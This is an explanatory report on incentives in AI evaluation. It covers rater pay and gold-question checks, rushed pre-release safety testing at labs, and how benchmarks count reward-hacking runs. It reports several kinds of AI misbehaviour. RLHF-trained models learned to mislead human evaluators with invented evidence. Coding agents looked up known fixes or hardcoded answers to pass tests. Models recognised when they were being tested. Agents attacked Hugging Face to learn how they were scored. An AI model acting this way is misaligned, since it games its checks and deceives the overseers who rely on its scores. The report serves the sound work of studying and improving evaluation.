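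| Hourly wage plus a bonus per task | Keep moving | Some rushing returns |
| Hourly wage with a limit on paid time per task | Stay under the limit | Raters avoid complex tasks |
| Price per task that depends on quality | Meet the quality standard | Someone must define quality, and raters dispute the results |

A limit on paid time per comparison can undo much of the benefit of an hourly wage. In the example above, suppose the vendor pays $20 an hour but for no more than 4 minutes per comparison. A rater who takes 8 minutes to check the facts earns $10 an hour.

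Vendors' incentives change with the payment method too. According to Mercor, a vendor that charges a fixed price per task has reason to find the cheapest workers, review their work as little as possible and keep its methods secret. Mercor itself adds a percentage to what the raters earn, so it benefits from recommending expensive experts, as it admits in the guide. Its advice to pay by the hour also suits its business, but it is sensible for customers who care more about accuracy than cost, because a developer that trains on bad judgments may have to train the model again.

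### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The developer or vendor (the principal) wants careful work but can't observe how careful the rater (the agent) is. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analysed a common solution, in which the company hides tasks with known answers, called gold questions, among the others and pays a bonus to raters who do well on them.

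In the simplest version of their model, the rater chooses an effort level θ between 0 and 1, the share of tasks to judge carefully. On the rest, the rater flips a coin. The company looks at the answers to n gold questions, estimates θ and pays

W₀ if the estimate fails the test, or W₀ + W_b if it passes

where W₀ is the base pay and W_b is the bonus. The rater chooses θ to make the expected value of G(pay) − E(θ) as large as possible. G is the satisfaction that money brings, and each extra dollar adds less of it than the one before. E is the cost of effort, which rises faster as the rater approaches perfect care.

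The company knows that the rater will reason this way, and sets the bonus and the pass mark accordingly. But a careful rater can still fail through bad luck, and someone who dislikes risk will want higher pay to accept that chance. The company therefore does worse than it would if it could see effort directly. Liu, Cai and colleagues proved that, with a well-designed bonus, this loss shrinks at least as fast as

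1 / √(n log n)

as the number of gold questions grows. That is slow. If the loss followed this formula exactly, a company using 100 gold questions would need about 320 to halve it.

Lengthening the test brings much slower improvement than ordinary statistics would suggest, because raters adjust their effort to it. If effort were fixed, a careful rater's chance of failing by bad luck would fall exponentially as the test got longer. But when the test becomes more accurate, a rater who was passing comfortably can ease off and still pass, so effort falls towards the level needed to pass. The company can raise the pass mark, but then bad luck can again make a careful rater fail.

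The companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found a better payment rule, in which pay rises steadily with the measured quality of the work instead of jumping at a pass mark. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, and no other payment rule can improve on that rate. Under this rule, one unlucky answer lowers a rater's pay only a little, whereas with a pass mark it can cost a rater near the threshold the whole bonus.

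### When there is no right answer

Gold questions work well for labelling photographs, because a picture either contains a cat or doesn't. But sensible people can disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better, and developers sometimes want to capture that disagreement. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it largely let crowdworkers "use their own intuitions" to define helpfulness and harmfulness.

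An expert who checks a rater's work learns little from a disagreement. Suppose 70% of careful people, experts included, prefer answer A. A careful rater and an expert will both choose A 49% of the time and both choose B 9% of the time, so they will agree 58% of the time. A rater who flips coins would agree with the expert 50% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of tasks and flips coins on the rest would agree 56.4% of the time. Even 500 checks could not reliably distinguish this last rater from one who is always careful, because the standard error would be about 2.2 percentage points and their agreement rates differ by only 1.6.

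The test works much better when 95% of careful people prefer A. A rater who is always careful then agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, compared with 82.4% for one who is careful on 80% of tasks.

*How Humans Help LLMs* estimated how many checks a company would need to bring the error rate down to a reasonable level in four real sets of preference data. Three of them would need between 100 and 500 checks per rater, even if the expert knew exactly how the public would vote on each pair. A rater might produce 1,000 judgments a week. A company that could afford to have experts check several hundred of them could hire the experts to do the rating instead.

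The paper suggests showing raters some of the same pairs twice and counting how often they make the same choice. If a careful rater would repeat their choice 95% of the time, one who is careful on 80% of tasks and chooses at random on the rest would repeat it 86% of the time, no matter how much the public disagrees. This check is cheap and avoids imposing an expert's taste, but it can't catch a rater who always picks the longer answer, because that rater is perfectly consistent. Both papers assume that careless raters choose at random, so their models leave out the shared shortcuts that do the most damage to a reward model.

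Gold questions can also miss shortcuts. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend questions that have a clear answer and look like the rest of the work, which they find by choosing the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model agreed with human raters on more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. However, a rater who skims will probably still choose correctly when the winner is obvious. Such questions can catch people who aren't reading at all, but they are a poor test of whether a rater would notice a false claim in a well-written answer.

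The researchers tried their questions on 90 raters recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. They compared realistic gold questions with crude ones that told raters which option to select. Raters who got all the realistic questions right did better on the rest of the task than those who missed at least one, and this gap was wider than for the crude questions. The experiment shows that realistic questions are better at identifying good raters, but not how much harder people work when a bonus depends on their answers to those questions.

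### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes a model better or only more persuasive. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training process described above.

In the reading part of the experiment, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, through the freelance site Upwork. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming part, 10 students with Python experience had 10 minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. The evaluators judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

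The researchers trained the reading model once with a reward model based on earlier judgments of similar arguments and once with another based on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they imitated a hurried human checker by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
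|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. Someone who relied on the evaluators would have concluded that all three models had improved, when they had mostly become more convincing. After the first kind of reading training, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

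The trained reading models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test an evaluator thought of.

Laziness doesn't explain the result. Evaluators in the reading task earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one, and they used the full three minutes. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work than on the original's. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether answers were actually correct, and these models became more accurate and misled people much less often.

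The three-minute time limit probably matters a great deal. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so raters couldn't check much even with a bonus for accuracy. Evaluators with more time might have caught many of the errors, but the experiment didn't test that. It also used small models from 2023, and its programming reward was only a stand-in for human judgment, although it matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as they matched each other's. The exact figures may not apply to current systems, but today's models write far more persuasively, and checking their work takes longer.

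Raters can struggle to judge answers even when the model hasn't learned to persuade them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building a large preference dataset, reports that trained annotators often couldn't tell with confidence which of two answers was better. Raters who could use AI tools to check facts and fill gaps in their knowledge produced more accurate data than those who couldn't, especially on tasks with objective answers. On one measure, accuracy was 87% with the tools and 81% without.

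### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater can also save time by letting a chatbot do the work. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $1 each to summarise medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries and recorded whether workers typed or pasted their text. They estimated that workers had used AI for 33% to 46% of the summaries. The sample was only 46 summaries, and ChatGPT could do the task in seconds.

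The newest estimate is far lower. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected chat histories from 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, so they didn't have to guess from writing style. They matched the histories with records of 712,930 completed studies from December 2022 to February 2026. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, they did so in only 1% of submissions, and 21 people accounted for 64% of the cases.

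The 1% figure leaves out Claude, Gemini and other chatbots, which most of these workers also used. But people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than other workers do. The platform matters too. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran the same short survey on two platforms in mid-2025 and found signs of AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk.

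None of these studies covers people who rate answers for AI developers. Raters who work for vendors might use AI more, since Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in longer and better-paid tasks, or less, because some vendors monitor their workers' screens. About half the AI-assisted submissions in their study involved multiple-choice answers or ratings, which Prolific's detector doesn't check because it covers only free text. This matters for preference data because a click on "answer A is better" looks the same whether a person or a chatbot made the choice.

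Workers on Prolific also rarely lost pay for using AI. Researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, compared with 99.7% of the others. In 60 cases the instructions clearly prohibited AI, and researchers paid the workers in all 60.

If many raters did copy a chatbot's opinions, they could inflate the scores of models that share those opinions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested a milder version of this with 410 annotators, some of whom saw an AI model's suggested label before choosing their own. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but did make them more confident and pulled their labels towards the model's. AI models graded against these labels scored much higher than they did against labels from people who saw no suggestions. For some labels, the rise was as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who asks people to approve a model's judgments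 and then tests the model against them is partly comparing the model with itself.

### Rejected work and low pay

Employers who suspect cheating often act on weak evidence. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had paid crowdworkers to write text. Of these, 44 had seen what they took to be AI-written answers. The most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast work, each of which 28 researchers mentioned. Only 5 had used automated detectors, which are unreliable anyway. Yet 17 of the 44 rejected the suspicious work, and 7 withheld payment. (Nine people admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.)

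A fluent, experienced worker can look like a cheat by these standards. If careful work is rejected about as often as careless work, a rater has less reason to be careful. A rater who doesn't know the standard may also guess what the reviewer will like instead of giving an honest opinion, so the developer learns the reviewer's taste.

Workers' complaints suggest this is a real concern. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, covers low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics. Both organisations campaign for better conditions, so their report isn't a neutral survey. Some workers blame their colleagues instead. Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a Reddit user who had earned almost $2,000 on the Outlier platform and complained about people who "tried to cheat and scam the system" and then objected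 to losing their accounts.

The principal-agent models treat such problems as ones that better tests and bonuses can solve. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, later retitled *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*, that this approach can make the data worse. They cite a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Children who had been promised a reward later drew less in their free time than the others, and the drawings they made for the reward were slightly worse. Santy and colleagues expect something similar on data platforms. As workers lose interest, companies add bonuses and tighten control, which drives out their remaining interest and encourages more shortcuts.

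Few people would compare chatbot answers all day for fun, so the analogy with children who love drawing is weak. But some raters, like Katya, do enjoy the work. She said it felt like having a real job, until the project disappeared. A longer contract would have given her one less reason to rush, without adding another test.

Santy and colleagues point to Wikipedia and Reddit as places where people produce good material without pay, and suggest collecting data through games. Unpaid judges have weaknesses too. Volunteers cast the Arena votes that helped make Wen and colleagues' reading model more misleading. The ESP Game, launched in 2004, got players to label millions of images, but Santy and colleagues know of no game that has kept supplying data for machine learning over the long term.

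## How release deadlines shape safety tests inside the labs

Raters hurry because of how vendors pay them. A developer's own safety testers usually earn a salary, but they hurry too, because they have to finish before a launch date that someone else in the company has chosen. If they run out of time, they find fewer faults, and the model looks safer than it is.

### What a safety evaluation involves

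To find out whether a model could help someone break into computers, testers might start by building a network with known weaknesses, then see how far the model gets. Tests become too easy as models improve, and harder ones can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a tougher version of one popular cybersecurity test would require unpublished software flaws. Each one can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

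Testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. They test different prompts, give the model tools and sometimes fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the dangerous task. A model that fails on the first day may succeed after weeks of this work.

Testers then run each test many times, because a model's behaviour varies between runs. They also read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. A low score can mean that the model lacked the skill, that it refused or that the testing software crashed, and often only the transcript shows which. Finally, someone decides whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

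Running existing tests is the easiest part to speed up, since computers do most of it. The other steps need skilled people, so a team with one week instead of three months will probably cut back on new tests, elicitation and reading transcripts. Weak elicitation makes a dangerous ability look smaller, and testers can't report problems in transcripts they haven't read. The safety report can still look complete, because it has a score for every test.

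### Why a short test flatters

Suppose a model deletes a user's files without permission in one run out of 1,000. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs reveal this at least once is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Runs | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once | What a clean result rules out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | Rates above 3% |
| 300 | 26% | Rates above 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Rates above 0.3% |
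| 3,000 | 95% | Rates above 0.1% |

If a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of runs, a team that stops after 300 runs has a 74% chance of missing it, and can then truthfully report "not observed". A team that sees nothing in 3,000 runs can use the same words, although its evidence is much stronger. The difference matters once the model is in wide use, because at a million runs a day, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 incidents and a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000.

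Extra runs help less if the rest of the testing is poor. If weak elicitation makes the behaviour ten times rarer in the test than in real use, 3,000 runs have only a 26% chance of revealing it, the same as 300 runs with strong elicitation. If reviewers notice only half of the incidents in the transcripts, the chance of catching one in 3,000 strongly elicited runs falls from 95% to 78%. And if the behaviour occurs only in unusual situations, running the same 30 scenarios 100 times each may never trigger it.

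Short tests do catch common faults. SecureBio needed only four days to report that a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra almost never refused to help evade DNA screening. But this fault appeared in about 98% of attempts, so finding it quickly is weak evidence that the same team would have found a rare one.

A lab can run thousands of tests at once, so a deadline limits the human work more than the number of runs. Reading 3,000 transcripts at five minutes each would take 250 hours.

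### A certain date and an uncertain hazard

Everyone in a company can see the drawbacks of delaying a release. Customers are waiting, the marketing department has made its plans, and a rival may launch first. The benefit of more testing is much harder to see, because testers who ask for another month usually can't say what they expect to find. If they find nothing, they may be blamed for the delay. If the company launches on time and nothing goes wrong, nobody learns whether the tests were adequate.

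A company can also decide against further testing after an honest calculation. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model has a serious fault of the one-in-1,000 kind, and that a longer test would raise the chance of finding it from 26% to 95%. The longer test then prevents a faulty release with probability

0.05 × (0.95 − 0.26) ≈ 3.5%

If such a release would cost the company $1 billion, the longer test saves it about $35 million on average. If the delay costs $50 million, the company does better by launching. But if the fault would also cost other people $4 billion, the longer test saves everyone combined about $173 million on average, far more than the delay costs. These numbers are invented, but any developer that bears only part of the harm has reason to test less than the public would want.

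Testers may resist this pressure because they care about safety or because a disaster would ruin their employer. But they work for the company that set the release date, and its managers usually make the final decision.

### One week for GPT-4o and days for o3

OpenAI squeezed its safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024). A member of the company's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, told the Washington Post that this was "just not the best way to do it" and that the team was rethinking its approach. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokeswoman, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

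Both sides agreed that the launch had put staff under strain, but disagreed about whether it had made the testing worse. Another complaint was that staff planned the launch party "before knowing if it was safe to launch", according to a source quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A company can still cancel a party, but such plans make a late warning more awkward to give.

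In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One current tester called the change reckless and said this was a time to be "more cautious, not less" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*).

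The contrast between six months and a few days may exaggerate the change, because OpenAI could presumably reuse tests and methods it had developed for GPT-4. More worryingly, testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing, a detail Windows Central repeats. Better tools might have found them sooner, but a team with a few days would have needed to work many times faster.

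The Financial Times also raised two technical complaints. One was that OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models to test how much they could help with threats such as biological weapons, but had done so only with older, less capable ones. The safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. This is an example of a developer skipping elicitation, and readers can check it in the public report without relying on anonymous sources.

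The other complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model still in training. A former technical employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Testing a checkpoint lets a company start testing earlier, but the result applies to the released model only if later training didn't change the tested behaviour.

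Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems at the time, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no common standard required fine-tuned tests and said automation had made its testing faster.

METR, which tested o3 before its release, publicly supported part of the account that unnamed testers gave the Financial Times. That April, it wrote that it had tested the model in a relatively short time, with only simple software to help it act, and that more effort to draw out the model's abilities would probably have produced higher scores.

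By July 2026, the complaint had spread to labs other than OpenAI. Some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with new models, sometimes days instead of weeks, and often had to share one connection that had a usage cap. Conditions still vary. METR had ten business days with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra about three weeks before its launch.

### Robinson's resignation and California's lawsuit

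David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026 that he had resigned after three and a half years. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson wrote that the company's sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

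Robinson criticised OpenAI's whole approach more than the length of any one test. Under this approach, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the company releases a model, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson as writing that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow in scale as the models become more capable.

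A good argument for iterative deployment is that the public can find faults that no test would. A million users will quickly run into behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs. Iterative deployment works well when each failure is small and the company can fix it afterwards. Robinson objects that failures are no longer small, and proposes that labs copy nuclear power plants and busy airports, where backup systems stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

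The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and continued its experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. It also says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

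The state still has to prove these allegations in court. They mainly concern how OpenAI contained its models during tests, so they are only indirect evidence that it rushed tests before a launch. The state also criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards during experiments. Testers often have a good reason to do this, since they can't measure what a model can do if it refuses every request, but removing safeguards makes secure containment more important.

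### How much automation can speed up

Automation is OpenAI's best answer to complaints about short safety tests. If software can do in three days what once took people three months, the length of a test is a poor measure of how carefully a model was tested.

Anthropic used to test the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons partly through a bug bounty, in which hundreds of people looked for jailbreaks (ways around the filters). It then built an automated system to do the same job, and compared the results with those of bounties it had run between April 20 and September 11, 2026. Its goal was for the system to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants together. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reports that it met this goal almost three months early.

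Anthropic set the goal and judged the result. The task also suits automation unusually well, because the target is defined in advance and the system can retry without limit. A team that doesn't yet know which dangerous behaviour to look for has a harder job, and software that runs old tests faster may not help them.

Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them. If a model behaves well whenever it notices a test, 3,000 runs may be no more informative than 300.

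### What the safety frameworks require

The large developers have published frameworks for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. These frameworks could protect testers from deadlines, for instance by setting a minimum amount of testing or letting someone outside the product team stop a launch.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. Leadership decides, and a board committee can overrule its decision. OpenAI did not commit to a minimum testing time. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it publicly acknowledged the change and judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

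OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023 (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The company's position on rivals may have changed too. That month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

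Anthropic's earlier policy included a commitment to pause AI development, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but the company dropped it in February 2026. In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made little sense to make such commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

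Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, defended the change in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work, but conceded that the company was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A critic on the discussion site LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the old policy as an explicit commitment.

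Anthropic now says that for each kind of dangerous ability, a developer should make "a strong argument" that the model will not cause catastrophic harm. It does not set a number of test runs or days for its ability thresholds, and says AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic says its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no Anthropic shares, has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports since April 2026, and that the trust approves the choice of reviewers. This gives people without a stake in the launch some influence over the evidence.

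The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a written safety case before the company releases a model that has reached a critical level of ability. One of the company's own governance bodies decides whether the case is good enough. The framework sets no minimum testing time. It also says that the company's safeguards would benefit society less if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

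Requiring a minimum number of days for safety testing might not help much, since a team could spend them running easy tests. A developer could instead commit to ruling out failure rates above a set limit. For example, testers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to rule out rates above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Managers who wanted an earlier launch would then have to speed up the runs or openly lower the standard.

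### Launches that developers delayed

If deadlines always won, developers would never postpone a launch for safety reasons. They did so several times in 2026.

| When | What the developer held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold | Monitoring and security had to catch up with the models |
| September | OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour |
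| November | Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks and limited its use by staff | Its safeguards against misuse were not yet good enough |

The September delay is the clearest evidence that testers can stop a launch. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the security concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later.

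Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would extend its six-week delay if the safety work had not progressed enough by January (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees to safety work (Constantin, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). It acted alone, although its policy had not required it to.

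More time for testing can reveal dangers that early results leave uncertain. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an earlier Astra model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its framework. After gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, it had concluded by September 1 that the model did meet that threshold and needed stronger safeguards, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. If OpenAI had stopped testing in early August and treated the uncertainty as good news, it would have understated the danger.

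All three delays came after the Hugging Face attack in July, when politicians, customers and the press were watching closely and another failure would have hurt the companies more. These cases therefore don't show how the companies behaved when fewer people were paying attention. But a company that moves an unannounced launch date has no reason to tell anyone, so there may have been many earlier delays that outsiders never heard about.

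A reputation for caution can also be worth money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that rivals copied some of them after losing candidates. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's success, but it describes a real incentive in favor of testing. The incentive is strongest for precautions that outsiders can see, such as a six-week delay that makes the news, and weaker for those they can't, such as an extra week of reading transcripts.

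### Testing before anyone uses the model

Developers could reduce the pressure of a launch date by testing throughout training. Staff who find a fault two months before launch have time to fix it without cancelling an announcement. Early tests could also catch harm that occurs before launch, which worries Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research.

The July attack showed how a company can miss such harm. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. Since then, OpenAI has required monitoring during reinforcement learning for its most capable models. Software checks every token the model produces and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin reports that this adds about 20% to the computing needed, which would matter to a company in a hurry.

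A clean result from a checkpoint tested during training can't replace a test of the final model, because a model can learn new behaviour in its last weeks. Developers would have to repeat at least some of the tests close to the deadline.

Labs face time pressure even when they haven't announced a launch, because employees want to use a new model for their research as soon as it works, and a lab that waits may fall behind. Anthropic plans to try waiting two weeks before it uses a new frontier model to train others. It has also given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture access to its models similar to what employees have. This access could let outside testers start long before a launch, though they would still need enough time to finish.

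## Scores that still count a model's cheating

Longer safety tests help little if nobody reads the record of what the model did. Software grades most coding and security tasks, and it usually checks only the final result, so a model can pass by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. This is called reward hacking. An overseer who finds such runs has to decide whether they still count toward the score.

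### A prime-number program that passes every test

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that tells whether a number is prime, and tests the function on 7, 9, 11 and 15. An honest solution looks for divisors. The model could instead write a function that answers "prime" for 7 and 11 and "not prime" for every other number. It would pass all four tests but give the wrong answer for 13.

Hiding the tests makes cheating harder, but a model may find the answers elsewhere, such as on a public website. It may also have memorised the hidden tests in training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have done so mainly to learn how they were being scored.

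NIST, the US standards agency, argued in November 2025 that a solution spoils a measurement if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule. NIST treats a model's willingness to ignore the spirit of its instructions as a separate problem.

### Four ways to count the same runs

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 runs and a reviewer finds that it cheated in 12 of those 60. The evaluator can count the 12 as successes, count them as failures, exclude them, or fix the flaw that allowed the cheating and repeat them.

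Cursor, the coding-tool company, has published enough figures to compare the four rules on a real benchmark. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) describes how Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, without telling the auditor which attempts had passed. The auditor judged that the model had looked up the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts. Cursor then cut off most internet access, removed the later history of each project and ran the test again. Jain did not publish the middle two figures in the last column, but they follow from Jain's numbers.

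| Rule for cheating runs | Example of 100 runs | Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 60% | 87.1% |
| Count as failures | 48% | about 32% |
| Exclude | 55% (48 of 88) | about 71% |
| Fix the flaw and repeat | 48% to 60% | 73.0% |

Counting the cheats as failures would have cut Claude's score by 55 points, although Claude could solve most of the tasks without cheating. Scale AI, which makes SWE-bench Pro, found a similar pattern. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model had copied published solutions on 351 tasks, and still passed 237 of them when it could no longer reach the site hosting the solutions. A model may look up an answer because that is quicker, even when it could have worked it out.

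Excluding the cheating runs gives a fair estimate only if the model cheats on typical tasks. If it cheats when it is stuck, excluding those runs removes hard tasks and raises the score. In the example of 100 runs, a model that could not have honestly solved any of the 12 tasks it cheated on should score 48%, but excluding them gives it 55%.

Repeating the runs is usually the best choice, but it costs the most, and the model may find another loophole. Results also vary between runs. When another team blocked leaks in SWE-bench Pro and corrected some of its tasks, 186 of one model's passes became failures, but 15 of its failures became passes.

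Counting cheats as successes is the least defensible rule for a test of skill. As NIST points out, it penalises models that follow the instructions. For example, a model with 55 honest passes would rank below one with 48 honest passes and 12 gained by cheating.

### How one rule changed an estimate from 11 hours to 270

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task at which it expects an AI agent to succeed half the time. It measures length by how long a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a curve to the agent's results on more than a hundred tasks. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length t is

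P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the time horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's standard rule is to count cheating runs as failures. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. Under the standard rule, METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

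A hypothetical example shows how the choice can matter so much. If b = 1 and an agent succeeds on 55% of eight-hour tasks, its time horizon is 8 × (0.55/0.45), or about 10 hours. If counting cheats raises its success rate to 75%, the horizon becomes 8 × 3 = 24 hours. Cheating on the longest tasks also flattens the curve, which lowers b. If b falls to 0.5, the horizon becomes 8 × 3² = 72 hours.

METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Under the standard rule, the 95% interval ran from 5 to 40 hours. When METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no data left for several informative long tasks, and the interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours. METR concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The inference was reasonable, but the cheating had made METR, an independent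 evaluator, rely more on OpenAI's own numbers.

Even the strict rule of counting cheats as failures can benefit a developer that wants its model to stay below a danger threshold, especially if the model could have done the task honestly. METR applied a rule it already used for other models, which is a good protection against choosing a rule because its result suits someone.

### Why checking costs money and points

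METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because of broken software and cheating. AI models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review those runs before METR changes any scores.

Suppose a developer pays its reviewers $100 an hour to spend 20 minutes on each of the 60 passing runs in the earlier example. The review costs $2,000 and lowers the developer's score from 60% to 48%. A rival with the same record that doesn't check its runs still reports 60% and appears to be 12 points ahead. The lost points probably matter more to the developer than the $2,000.

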